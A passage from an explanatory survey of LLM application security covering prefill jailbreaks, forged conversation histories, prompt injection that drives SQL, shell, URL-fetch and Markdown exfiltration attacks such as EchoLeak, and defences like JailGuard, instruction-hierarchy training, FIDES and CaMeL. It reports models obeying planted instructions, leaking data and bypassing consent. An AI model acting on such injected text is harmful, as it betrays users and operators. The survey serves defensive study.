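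Repeated attempts will sometimes succeed without a prefill, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without one. DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful help on 83% of the requests, which means the prefill added fairly little. Most of the other large recent models refused much more consistently until the researchers added a prefill.

Newer models seem to resist the crudest version, in which the response opens with a short, generic agreement to help. This worked on about 20% of requests, averaged over six recent models and settings. A similar opening worked far more often against Llama 3 8B in Jiang and colleagues' tests, though the two studies used different requests and judges. Openings that referred to the specific request worked much more often than generic ones.

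Reasoning before the answer also helped one model, gpt-oss-120b, resist the attack. The model gave harmful help on 25% of requests when the attacker wrote the start of its reasoning, but on at least 99% when the attacker left the reasoning empty and wrote the start of the final answer. Skipping the reasoning made the model worse at mathematics, by 10 to 54 percentage points depending on the opening, but this may not matter to an attacker who wants facts. Struppek and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

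Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can instead download a version with its refusals removed. In this study, such versions answered about as many harmful requests as the prefilled originals. Prefilling matters more to a company that hosts a model for others, since its customers can't change the weights but may be able to supply the start of the model's reply. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' interfaces support prefilling. An application that needs a fixed opening can add it on the server and reject any sent by the client.

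### Keeping the record on the server or signing it

The direct way to prevent forged history is to keep the conversation on the server. The browser sends a session identifier and one new message. The server checks that the session belongs to this user, labels the message "user" and adds it to its own record. The client then cannot submit an assistant or system message. Russinovich and Salem recommend this but point out that storing every user's history can be expensive.

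The alternative is to let the browser keep the history and have the server sign it. After each turn the server computes a short tag from the history and a secret key $k$:

$$t_n = \text{MAC}_k(s \,\|\, n \,\|\, H_n).$$

Here $s$ identifies the session and its user, $n$ is the number of turns, and $H_n$ is the full list of messages with their roles. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The browser returns the history and the tag with the next message. The server recomputes the tag and rejects the request if it differs from the one the browser returned.

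The tag must cover the session and the roles as well as the text. Without the session, a user can submit a genuine history from a different conversation, and without the roles, they can relabel their own message as a system message. The check must also reject an unfinished assistant message from the client, or users can still prefill the model's reply.

The key is essential because anyone can compute an ordinary hash, which protects the history only if the attacker can't replace the stored hash. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested an attacker who could change both the history and its hash, and their system detected none of 20 attempts.

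A user can also undo later turns by sending back an older history with its older tag, since both are genuine. The server can prevent this by storing the latest turn number for each session, which takes far less storage than the conversation. But many chat applications deliberately let people go back and change a question. Accepting older histories is useful there, because users can start a new branch from any earlier point without being able to write the assistant's replies. A shop that allows one discount per conversation should record the discount in its own database, where going back in the chat can't erase it.

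*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, which is how to keep conversation records that could serve as evidence in court. Such a record has to cover edited questions, regenerated answers, deletions and several devices. It must also be safe from the company that runs the service, which could alter a history and sign it again with its own key. The system links the turns of each branch with hashes, combines all the branches and conversations in an account into one value, and has both the user and the server sign that value. In a prototype, the cryptographic steps took at most a few milliseconds and added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text. A shop's chatbot doesn't need the user's signature to stop visitors from forging messages, but the short times suggest that speed is a poor reason to leave a history unsigned.

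### What a valid signature proves

A valid tag proves that the history is the one the server signed, but not that its content is true or safe. If a visitor argues with a shop's assistant until it wrongly agrees to a refund, the server will sign that reply like any other, and it will pass verification on the next turn as a genuine assistant message.

In an unreviewed preprint, Giovanny and two colleagues, all independent researchers, ran 15-turn conversations and inserted a false claim into the stored history at the fifth turn. Before each call to the model, their system compared a hash of the history with the hash it had saved. It caught the change in all 126 conversations on each of two models and raised no false alarms in 600 conversations with an unaltered history. A correctly programmed hash check should catch every change, whichever model the application uses, so the result mainly confirms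 that the program worked.

With the checks on, the median reply took 12% longer on one model and 14% longer on the other, both above the 5% limit the researchers had set. Computing the hash takes only microseconds, so most of the delay probably came from the network or the model service.

The same check caught none of the hostile instructions that arrived in the current message, because they did not change the history. Two other defences looked for text presented as an instruction, and either removed its special formatting or refused to follow it. With either defence, the models accepted the attacker's false claim in at most 1.2% of turns. The researchers then reworded the instruction as an accepted fact, without the brackets and phrases that the defences looked for. The model accepted the claim in 49.5% of turns with one defence, 47.7% with the other, and 48.6% with neither.

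The rewording test used one model and 20 conversations per condition, and the researchers call it exploratory. Another model judged whether each reply accepted the claim. The two defences made no visible difference. A signature would not have helped either, because the reworded text was in a new message that the user was allowed to send.

A signature can't protect the hiring service's text box, because the service lets the recruiter edit the prompt and would have to accept the changes. The server should instead keep the template, the CV and the policy passages, and accept from the browser only what the recruiter is entitled to write, such as the job description and a note about the candidate. If the recruiter spots an error in the text extracted from the CV, the service can save the correction separately under the recruiter's name. The recruiter could still write an unfair note, but the employer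 would know who wrote it.

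## When model output drives other software

In the third stage of the pipeline, the model's answer becomes input to another program. If that program is a database engine, a command shell or a browser, it can run parts of the answer as commands. An attacker who wants an effect outside the model therefore often needs two injections. The first gets the model to write a certain text, and the second is that text, which must change what the next program does.

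*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* argues that the weakness at the second step is usually an old one, such as a program that runs any query it receives. The model usually doesn't create this weakness but gives outsiders a new way to reach it. *When Prompts Go Rogue*, by the security company JFrog, calls a prompt injection "integrated" if the model is linked to something that can act, and "isolated" if it isn't.

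Only a small share of the known vulnerabilities in LLM software involve the model's output. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and worked out how an attacker would exploit them. Only 41 needed a model as a step in the attack. In 20 of these, the application ran code or expressions that the model had written, and in 7 it ran a query. In another 7, the model chose a tool or its arguments. In 4, a page displayed the output unsafely, and in 3, the fault was in the software that parsed or dispatched the output.

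About half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) were rated critical, a larger share than among conventional vulnerabilities. The paper gives the difference as 30.3% in one place and 35.1% in another, and 41 cases are too few for a precise comparison. These flaws were also hard to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of coding agent and model, and on average 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. A patch can easily block an attack by breaking the feature, because the attacker's text and the useful output take the same route.

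### Databases

An attacker can target a database by getting the model to write SQL. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a job-listing site with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The model turned each question into a SQL query, the program ran the query, and the model wrote a reply from the results. With LangChain's standard prompt, an attacker who knew no SQL could change another user's record or list the whole user table by asking in plain English. This worked in all 30 attempts.

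The researchers then added two rules to the prompt, one to write only queries that read data and one to return only the current user's information. Attackers got past both in all 30 attempts, bypassing the second by claiming to be someone else.

An attacker could also plant text in a job advertisement and wait for another user to ask about jobs. When the chatbot read the advertisement, it changed the email address on a victim's account, then answered the user's question without mentioning the advertisement. The attack worked in all 30 attempts on a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question.

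These attacks are now mostly of historical interest as tests of models. Pedro and colleagues repeated them on other models from 2023 with similar results, although they couldn't reproduce the change of email address on GPT-4. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* reports that similar techniques failed against the newer models it tested in April 2026. The defences remain more useful because they don't depend on which model the application uses.

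A parameterised query isn't enough here. It protects the structure of a query that the developer wrote, whereas this chatbot lets the model write the structure. Pedro and colleagues therefore gave the chatbot a database account that could only read, which blocks every change whatever the model writes. To protect other people's data, they also rewrote each query so that a sensitive table contained only the current user's rows:

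$$T \rightarrow T_u = \{\, r \in T : \text{owner}(r) = u \,\}.$$

Here $T$ is the table, $r$ is a row and $u$ is the user's identity, which the server must take from the login, not the conversation. The model's query can select every row, but the database returns only those that belong to $u$. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average.

In tests on a bookshop application, the two measures together covered every attack except one, in which planted text made the chatbot give a false answer. That attack needed no forbidden query, so the database could not block it.

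An ordinary lookup can also disclose data to the wrong person. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a shop's chatbot that accepted an order number from any visitor and returned the customer's email and delivery address. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so a visitor could try one after another. The lookup should have checked that the order belonged to the person asking.

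The hiring service's code can contain one fixed, parameterised SQL update that changes one applicant's record, with the applicant's identifier taken from the upload. The model then does not need to write any SQL.

### Shells and code runners

A code runner accepts a whole programming language, so an attacker who controls the code can do anything the process is allowed to do. Early LLM frameworks often had the model write a short program, for example to solve a mathematical problem, and then ran it on the server. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool for finding such features. It traces paths through a framework's source code from the functions that application developers call to functions that execute code.

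LLMSmith found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen let an attacker run code remotely and one gave access to files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The researchers also attacked 51 applications that they chose because their features suggested the same weakness. They succeeded against 17, running code on 16 and injecting SQL into one. Because they chose the applications this way, the one-third success rate is not an estimate for LLM applications in general.

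The safest approach is to replace the programming language with something narrower. A calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs can answer many mathematical questions, and no input can make it open a file. An application that needs to run programs should do so in a sandbox with no stored passwords or network access. Liu and colleagues objected that conventional sandboxes are large and that strict limits could break some features. The limits should therefore be designed around the feature, but the code should still be kept off the main server.

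A shell also treats certain characters as separators between commands. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a flaw in a server that ran Amazon cloud commands for coding assistants (CVE-2025-5277). An instruction hidden in a project file could lead the assistant to add a second command to a legitimate one, and the server would run both. If the server had started one named program directly with a list of arguments, instead of using a shell, the separator would have been ordinary text.

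GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, disclosed a flaw in its AI agents on 13 October 2026 (CVE-2026-96893). According to GCVE's list of public vulnerability records, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a logged-in user could under certain conditions insert crafted content into an agent's instructions and make commands run in other users' names. An investigator who trusted the logs might blame the wrong person.

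According to the record, the flaw came from how GitLab assembled the conversation for the model, so the mistake was in the first stage of the pipeline, although the commands ran in the third. GitLab rated its severity 7.3 out of 10. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 fix it. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

### Tools that fetch web addresses

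A tool that fetches any web address can reach pages inside the company's network that outsiders can't. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* measured this risk by building a concert-ticket site whose assistant could fetch addresses, along with administrative pages that only the server could open. In April 2026, the researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models.

With a permissive system prompt, an attacker could get the assistant to open a page that deleted a user. The attack worked every time on five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and never on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. A stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses stopped all the direct requests. The researchers then planted a concert review claiming that the list had been extended. Llama 3.3 70B opened the forbidden page and disclosed personal data in all ten attempts, while the other six models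 never did.

The list of forbidden addresses was only text in the prompt, so the model had to apply it, although the paper says the list catches these addresses before the model can reason about them. A false statement in a review was enough to change how Llama applied the list. The ten attempts were all in one conversation, where an early refusal or success could influence later ones, so they give less evidence than ten separate conversations would.

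The assistant could have supplied an event's identifier instead of an address. The program would then have checked that the event existed and built the address itself.

### Browsers and Markdown

A browser runs the scripts it finds in a page. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a 2024 demonstration on DeepSeek's chat page in which the model decoded an encoded string into HTML, and the page displayed the result as part of itself. The script in that HTML could read the user's login token. A filter looking for scripts in the user's message would have missed it because the string was encoded. The page should instead check the model's output just before displaying it, either by escaping it or by allowing only a short list of harmless tags.

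A page that removes scripts can still leak data if it loads images. Many chat pages accept Markdown, so an answer can include a link or an image from another website. The image's address can contain data, and the browser sends that address to the other website when it requests the image.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) used this behaviour to get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account of its discoverers, Aim Labs. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions led it to put confidential details into an image's address. Several controls should have prevented the leak:

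| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | The email read like a normal request to its human recipient |
| Filter that removed outside links from answers | It missed an alternative Markdown notation |
| Need for the user to click a link | The program displaying the answer loaded images automatically |
| Browser rule that limited where images could come from | A permitted Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses |

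Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers that May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production AI system, but "weaponized" is too strong for a demonstration by researchers who reported it privately. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that required the user to click a link and had already been seen in a dozen products.

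Reddy and Gujral recommend stricter filters and browser rules, among other measures. A filter that searches the answer for links has to cover every way of writing one. Letting the Markdown software parse the answer first, then removing every image that the application didn't supply, is more reliable because all the notations produce the same kind of image element after parsing. The browser rule should also exclude any service that fetches addresses on behalf of others.

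### Email and other models

An email has header lines for the recipient and subject, followed by the body. If a program copies model output into a header without removing line breaks, the output could add another recipient. The hiring service can avoid this by taking the address from the applicant's record and writing the subject itself. The body is harder to protect because a person interprets it. An offer or a false promise needs no special characters, and the applicant has reason to believe it because the email comes from the employer.

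If the output goes to another model, an attacker can write instructions in ordinary prose, which the program can't make safe by escaping special characters. Pedro and colleagues had a second model, acting as a guard, inspect the results of each database query before the chatbot read them. The guard added about 0.4 seconds and stopped the planted texts in their tests, but they call it a partial defence because an attacker can inject instructions into the guard too. When one model only has to pass a decision to another, the program can restrict it to a fixed set of values. If the model passes on a summary of a CV, the summary is no more trustworthy than the CV.

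### Internal data in a support assistant's replies

A model's answer can do harm even if it is only displayed in the chat window. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a test by the security company Quarkslab of a client's support assistant. The assistant consisted of several agents, a router that chose between them, and a safety classifier. The testers made more than 200 attempts to extract internal information. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed.

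The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and asked only for a different output format. Attempt 131 produced the first leak. The assistant answered a question about an insurance claim normally in prose, but when asked to answer it in raw JSON, it returned the tool's raw output. The testers later obtained the names of the agents, the arguments of tool calls, the classifier's output, and procedures written for support staff, but never the system prompt.

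El Yadini published examples from a laboratory copy that used GPT-4.1 mini, because Quarkslab didn't know which model the customer used. The copy shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

El Yadini argues that a rule in the system prompt checks only the question, and that filtering the output is the only fix that works. The output does need checking, since the program in the copy sent the model's text to the user unchanged. But the developer could also keep the classifier's result and the staff procedures out of the input to any customer-facing model. That would protect them even if a filter missed the same facts in another format.

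### Whether valid output is safe output

The fixed JSON fields help protect the hiring service. Because the verdict can only be "advance" or "reject", the applicant can't use that field to send SQL to the database or a script to the recruiter's browser.

It's tempting to conclude that any answer that passes the check is safe. Let $Y$ be the set of verdicts that the schema allows, and let $C(x)$ be the set of verdicts that the facts about applicant $x$ support. The parser checks that

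$$y \in Y,$$

but the employer needs

$$y \in C(x).$$

Suppose the job requires a nursing licence and the applicant's has expired. Then $Y$ contains "advance" and "reject", while $C(x)$ contains only "reject". If a planted instruction makes the model return "advance", the answer fits the schema even though the attacker chose it. A stricter schema can't fix this, because the service must be able to return "advance" for other applicants.

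The schema limits how much an attacker can do with each field. A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. But the letter field can hold several hundred words, enough to disclose a policy passage or make a false promise, and the parser checks only that it contains text.

Two vulnerabilities from 2026 show the same problem in tool calls, where the software accepted arguments that bypassed a person's consent. The GCVE list includes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which let agents run Python code after a person had agreed. A crafted prompt could pass a setting that turned off the request for consent (CVE-2026-78379). Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. In MoviePilot, a web page or a torrent's description could lead the model to run a system command and mark it as already confirmed (CVE-2026-77931). Consent has to come from the person through a separate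 channel, so that the model's output cannot supply it.

The parser can also be vulnerable. One example from Ma and colleagues is a flaw in the vLLM code that reads tool calls from model output. The danger arises during parsing, before any check of the values.

### From a sentence in the PDF to a wrong email

Suppose the applicant with the expired licence adds a sentence to the CV in white text. It instructs the model to return "advance", list a current licence among the reasons, and write a letter saying that the employer has completed the licence check, although no one there has checked anything.

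The sentence enters the prompt with the rest of the CV, and the recruiter submits the prompt without reading it. The model follows its instruction, and the parser accepts the answer. The service then changes the applicant's database row from "screening" to "advance" and sends the letter.

| Step | Boundary crossed | What a check could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text | From the applicant's file into the service | Compare the text with an image of the page and find the hidden sentence |
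| Fill the template | From the applicant's data into the developer's prompt | Mark where the CV begins and ends |
| Submit the prompt | From the service's draft to a request in the recruiter's name | Let the recruiter notice the sentence |
| Query the model | From text to a decision | Make the model less likely to obey, without certainty |
| Parse the answer | From the model into ordinary code | Reject malformed answers, but not this one |
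| Update the row | From the model's opinion to the employer's record | Look up the licence in the official register |
| Send the letter | From the service to an outsider | Use fixed wording and wait for approval |

The comparison at extraction is the earliest check that could have stopped this attack, because the sentence was invisible on the page. It would not have caught the same sentence if it had been visible.

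The earliest check that doesn't depend on recognising the applicant's instruction comes just before the database update. The service can look up the licence using the applicant's verified identity and refuse to record "advance" if the licence has expired. This also catches an ordinary lie about the licence in the CV. It covers only facts that someone else records, so a false claim to have led a team would still get through.

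To protect the letter separately, the employer's staff can write one version for each verdict, and the code can choose between them and add the applicant's name. Even if the verdict was wrong, the letter then couldn't contain a claim that the employer had checked the licence. The service could save the model's verdict in the database as a recommendation and let only the recruiter change the applicant's status.

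### Output that returns as input

The database row remains after the wrong email is sent. It contains the model's verdict and reasons, including the false statement about the licence. A week later, another recruiter asks an internal assistant to compare the 50 applicants marked "advance". The assistant reads the row as part of the employer's own records, although the false statement came from the applicant. A filter that examines uploaded CVs doesn't examine the statement again.

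The row might also contain an instruction. If the applicant got the first model to copy one into its reasons, the second model would read it alongside the other 49 applicants' records and might rank them unfairly. The internal assistant may also have permissions that the screening service lacks, such as access to salary data. The attackers in Pedro and colleagues' job advertisement experiment and in the concert review example on the ticket site didn't need a first model to copy their instructions, because they wrote the stored text themselves.

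Support tickets create the same kind of loop. A public chatbot summarises a customer's complaint in a ticket, and an agent used by staff later reads the ticket to decide on a refund. The customer can influence what the staff agent reads without being able to talk to it. An assistant's memory works in much the same way.

A document can spread the text further than a ticket or a database row. If an HR officer asks a model to summarise recent hiring decisions and saves the result in the policy store, the screening service may retrieve the summary when it assesses other applicants. Deleting the original CV would not remove the text from the summary.

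To prevent this, the service has to record where each piece of model output came from. The reasons in the applicant's row should be labelled as written by the model after reading that applicant's CV, and in any later program they should be treated as no more trustworthy than the CV. The label has to stay attached when the text is copied or summarised, so a comparison of 50 applicants would be labelled as depending on 50 untrusted documents. Nearly everything a model writes in a hiring database will have such a label, so the employer can't exclude all of it, but can still show it to recruiters while keeping it away from any model that can change a record or send an email.

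## Defences across the whole pipeline

A record of where each piece of text came from protects an application only if some program uses it. Such a program limits what the application can do after an attacker has misled the model. Developers can also try to stop an attack earlier by screening the input before it reaches the model or by training the model to separate instructions from data.

| Strategy | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
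|---|---|---|
| Screening the input | Attacks look or behave differently from ordinary requests | Nothing; developers know only its error rates on the attacks they tested |
| Training the model | What the model learned from examples carries over to new attacks | Nothing; attacks succeed less often |
| Limiting effects | The source labels, the policies and the software that enforces them are correct | Untrusted text can't cause a forbidden action, even if the model obeys it |

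### Screening by altering the input

Zhang and colleagues built their detector, JailGuard, on the observation that attacks are fragile. Many attack prompts depend on an elaborate template or come from a long automated search, so a small change can break them. An ordinary question usually gets much the same answer with an extra comma in it. JailGuard checks each request in five steps:

1. It makes eight slightly altered copies of the input.
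2. It sends each copy to the application's own model and collects the answers.
3. It turns each answer into a list of numbers and calculates the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every pair of answers.
4. It divides each answer's similarities by their total, which gives a distribution $Q_i(k) = S_{ik} / \sum_m S_{im}$.
5. It compares every two distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

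$$D_{ij} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \log \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

JailGuard flags the input if any $D_{ij}$ reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images. It also flags the input if the model refused all eight copies, since eight refusals would look alike.

Suppose there are only three copies, and the first two get identical answers. If the third answer has a similarity of 0.9 to the others, the divergence between its distribution and theirs is about 0.005, and the input passes. If the similarity is 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19, and JailGuard flags the input.

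For text, the default setting chooses at random among adding punctuation, translating the input into another language and back, and inserting a meaningless string. The insertions fall mostly in the sentences with the most frequent words, because role-playing jailbreaks tend to repeat a character's name and rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 samples covering 15 types of attack. It classified 86.14% of the text samples and 82.90% of the image samples correctly, while the best competing methods scored 74.33% and 70.70%. The tests used GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, an early open model that accepts images, so the results are dated.

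The figures are probably also too favourable, because the researchers used 70% of the data to choose the thresholds and the mix of alterations, then reported results on the whole dataset. They tested an attacker who knew how JailGuard picks important sentences and added harmless text to mislead it, which lowered detection by at most six percentage points. But that attacker didn't try to undermine the whole method by writing an attack that still works after small changes.

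In the hiring service, if a planted sentence reliably makes the model return "advance", all eight copies will produce similar answers and JailGuard may pass the CV. An honest but borderline candidate might get "advance" from some copies and "reject" from others, which could raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with open-ended requests, such as asking for chat group names, because the model's answers vary even without an attack.

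### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

On text, JailGuard caught 86.10% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.83% of harmless inputs. Attacks made up 40% of the text samples in the test set, and about four in five alarms were correct. In most applications, attacks are a far smaller share of inputs, so at the same detection rates a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the application receives 100,000 requests. JailGuard would catch about 86 of the 100 attacks and flag about 13,816 of the 99,900 harmless requests. The chance that an alarm is real is

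$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8610}{0.001 \times 0.8610 + 0.999 \times 0.1383} \approx 0.6\%,$$

or about one in 161. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The checks would also need 800,000 extra model calls. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking one request takes one to two seconds if the eight copies run at the same time, and costs about a cent at GPT-3.5 prices. They suggest using four to six copies when the budget is tight, though this makes detection slightly worse.

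A better detector helps less than one might expect, because when attacks are rare, most of its alarms can still be false. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's 2026 PDF detector had a false-alarm rate of 4%. If one file in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one in 41 of its alarms would be real.

Screening is therefore more useful when an alarm has a mild consequence. The hiring service could send a flagged CV to a recruiter to read in full, which takes some time but doesn't penalise an honest applicant. If it rejected flagged CVs automatically, almost all the applicants it rejected this way would be honest.

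### Training the model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model to rank instructions by their source. System messages come first, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier outputs and finally tool results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but shouldn't sell them a car for one dollar.

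The OpenAI researchers made two sorts of training example. For instructions that fit together, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. If $s$ is the developer's instruction, $x$ the genuine data and $a$ the attacker's addition, the training pair is

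$$(s,\; x \oplus a) \;\longrightarrow\; M(s, x),$$

where $M(s, x)$ is the model's answer without the attack. To get realistic attacks on web browsing, they trained another model to write injections into search results and rewarded it when it misled the target.

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They report that its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests it should have followed. They trained it to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, so the same training could make a model disregard the hiring service's genuine policy rules if they arrived in a tool result.

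Other researchers have trained models on a format with separate fields for instructions and data. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, marks the fields with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. Some of its training examples have an extra instruction planted in the data field, and the target output is always the answer to the genuine instruction.

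SecAlign, by an overlapping team, gives the model two answers to each attacked input $x$. The preferred answer $y^+$ follows the developer's instruction, and the rejected answer $y^-$ follows the planted one. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model learns to prefer $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the original did. StruQ rewards the right answer but does not explicitly penalise the attacker's. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, applies preference training to open-weight Llama models and adds a role for untrusted data to the chat template.

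In the hiring service, the CV could go in the data field only if the service kept it separate from the recruiter's edited prompt.

Independent tests show that training has not removed the weakness from commercial models. Models still followed some planted instructions in Kaya and colleagues' experiment with a hostile review, even when the instructions came in a tool result, and in Yang and colleagues' 2026 memory tests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing Nasr and colleagues, that defences that rely on recognising patterns have proved fragile when attackers adapt to them.

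### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control, which programmers used long before language models, labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached when a program copies or combines the data. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) applies the technique by separating the part of an application that plans from the part that carries out the plan. The planner is a model that receives only trusted information. The executor can process any data, and a monitor keeps results that depend on untrusted data from returning to the planner.

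One of their examples shows why labels have to follow the data. A user asks an assistant to append an outside file to an internal one and send the result to a doctor. An instruction hidden in the outside file is now part of a file the assistant created. If the assistant reads that file before sending it, it may obey the instruction and send patient data to an attacker. With labels, the combined file counts as untrusted because one of its sources was, so the planner never receives its text.

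Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker can't influence the plan in such a system. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it still holds when the developer changes models. But it assumes that the labels are right and the tools are trustworthy.

Microsoft's FIDES adds labels for confidentiality and lets the planner receive more. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$) and write $\sqcup$ for the label of a combination:

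$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U.$$

The strictest policy allows an action with consequences only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = T,$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments. A developer can relax this for some arguments. For example, an email tool could require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

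For confidentiality, the label can list who may read each piece of data. Text derived from two sources may go only to people who may read both. Suppose the recruiter, HR staff and the applicant may read the CV, but only the recruiter and HR staff may read the hiring policy. A letter that a model wrote after reading both would carry the label "recruiter and HR staff", so the service would refuse to send it to the applicant. This stops a policy passage from leaking even if nobody recognises it in the letter. It also blocks harmless letters written the same way, which is another reason to use fixed wording.

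If the planner read an untrusted email, everything it decided afterwards would be untrusted too. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have the contents sent to a colleague without reading them. If it needs a summary, it can call a quarantined model, which processes the text but can't use any tools.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed when not under attack.

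| System | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with the same checks grew to 16 points. GPT-4o and o1 are both old now, and some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, so newer models might complete more tasks.

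The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers ran the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real developer has to label fields without knowing where attacks will come from. They also didn't count attacks that changed the text of a result without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. FIDES doesn't claim to prevent those, but a false summary can still do harm. Its threat model also excludes hostile tool descriptions.

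### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, has the planner write a complete program before anything untrusted enters the process. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant built this way to invite an applicant to an interview if the applicant's nursing licence is valid. The planner receives the request and a list of tools, but not the CV. It might write:

```
cv = read_file("application_17.pdf")
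licence = quarantined_model("Find the licence number", cv)
if register.is_valid(licence):
    send_invitation("applicant_17")
```

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
2. When the program has to understand the CV, the interpreter calls the quarantined model. That model can't use tools and returns its answer in a fixed structure.
3. The interpreter tags each value with information about its source and permitted uses. In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities.
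4. If the program derives a new value from a tagged one, the new value gets the tag too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the design, each policy is a Python function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

If the CV contains an instruction to email the employer's salary data, the quarantined model may follow it but has no email tool. The program has no line that reads salary data, and the attacker can't add one. Foerster and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, which means the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

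The applicant can still influence the values in the program. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model return another nurse's licence number, and the register would confirm that the number is valid. The plan would run as written but invite the wrong person. To prevent this, the service has to check that the number belongs to the applicant.

Tags help defend against some attacks on values. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted tag, so a policy can block anything from being sent to it. The paper also proves a noninterference theorem, which formally states what untrusted data can't affect.

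Each CaMeL policy applies to one tool call at a time, a limit that *CaMeLoT* tries to remove. A rule such as "never send an invitation before checking the licence" is about the order of several calls, so a policy for a single call doesn't express it naturally.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out other gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's own request, which is a problem if the user has pasted in text from an attacker. It can also leak information through side channels. For example, if a program repeats an action a secret number of times, anyone who can count the repetitions learns the number.

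### What the separation costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. The figure needs a better source, because their citation for CaMeL leads to a different paper and they work for a security company that proposes improvements to the design. They also note that separating planning from reading roughly doubles the number of model calls.

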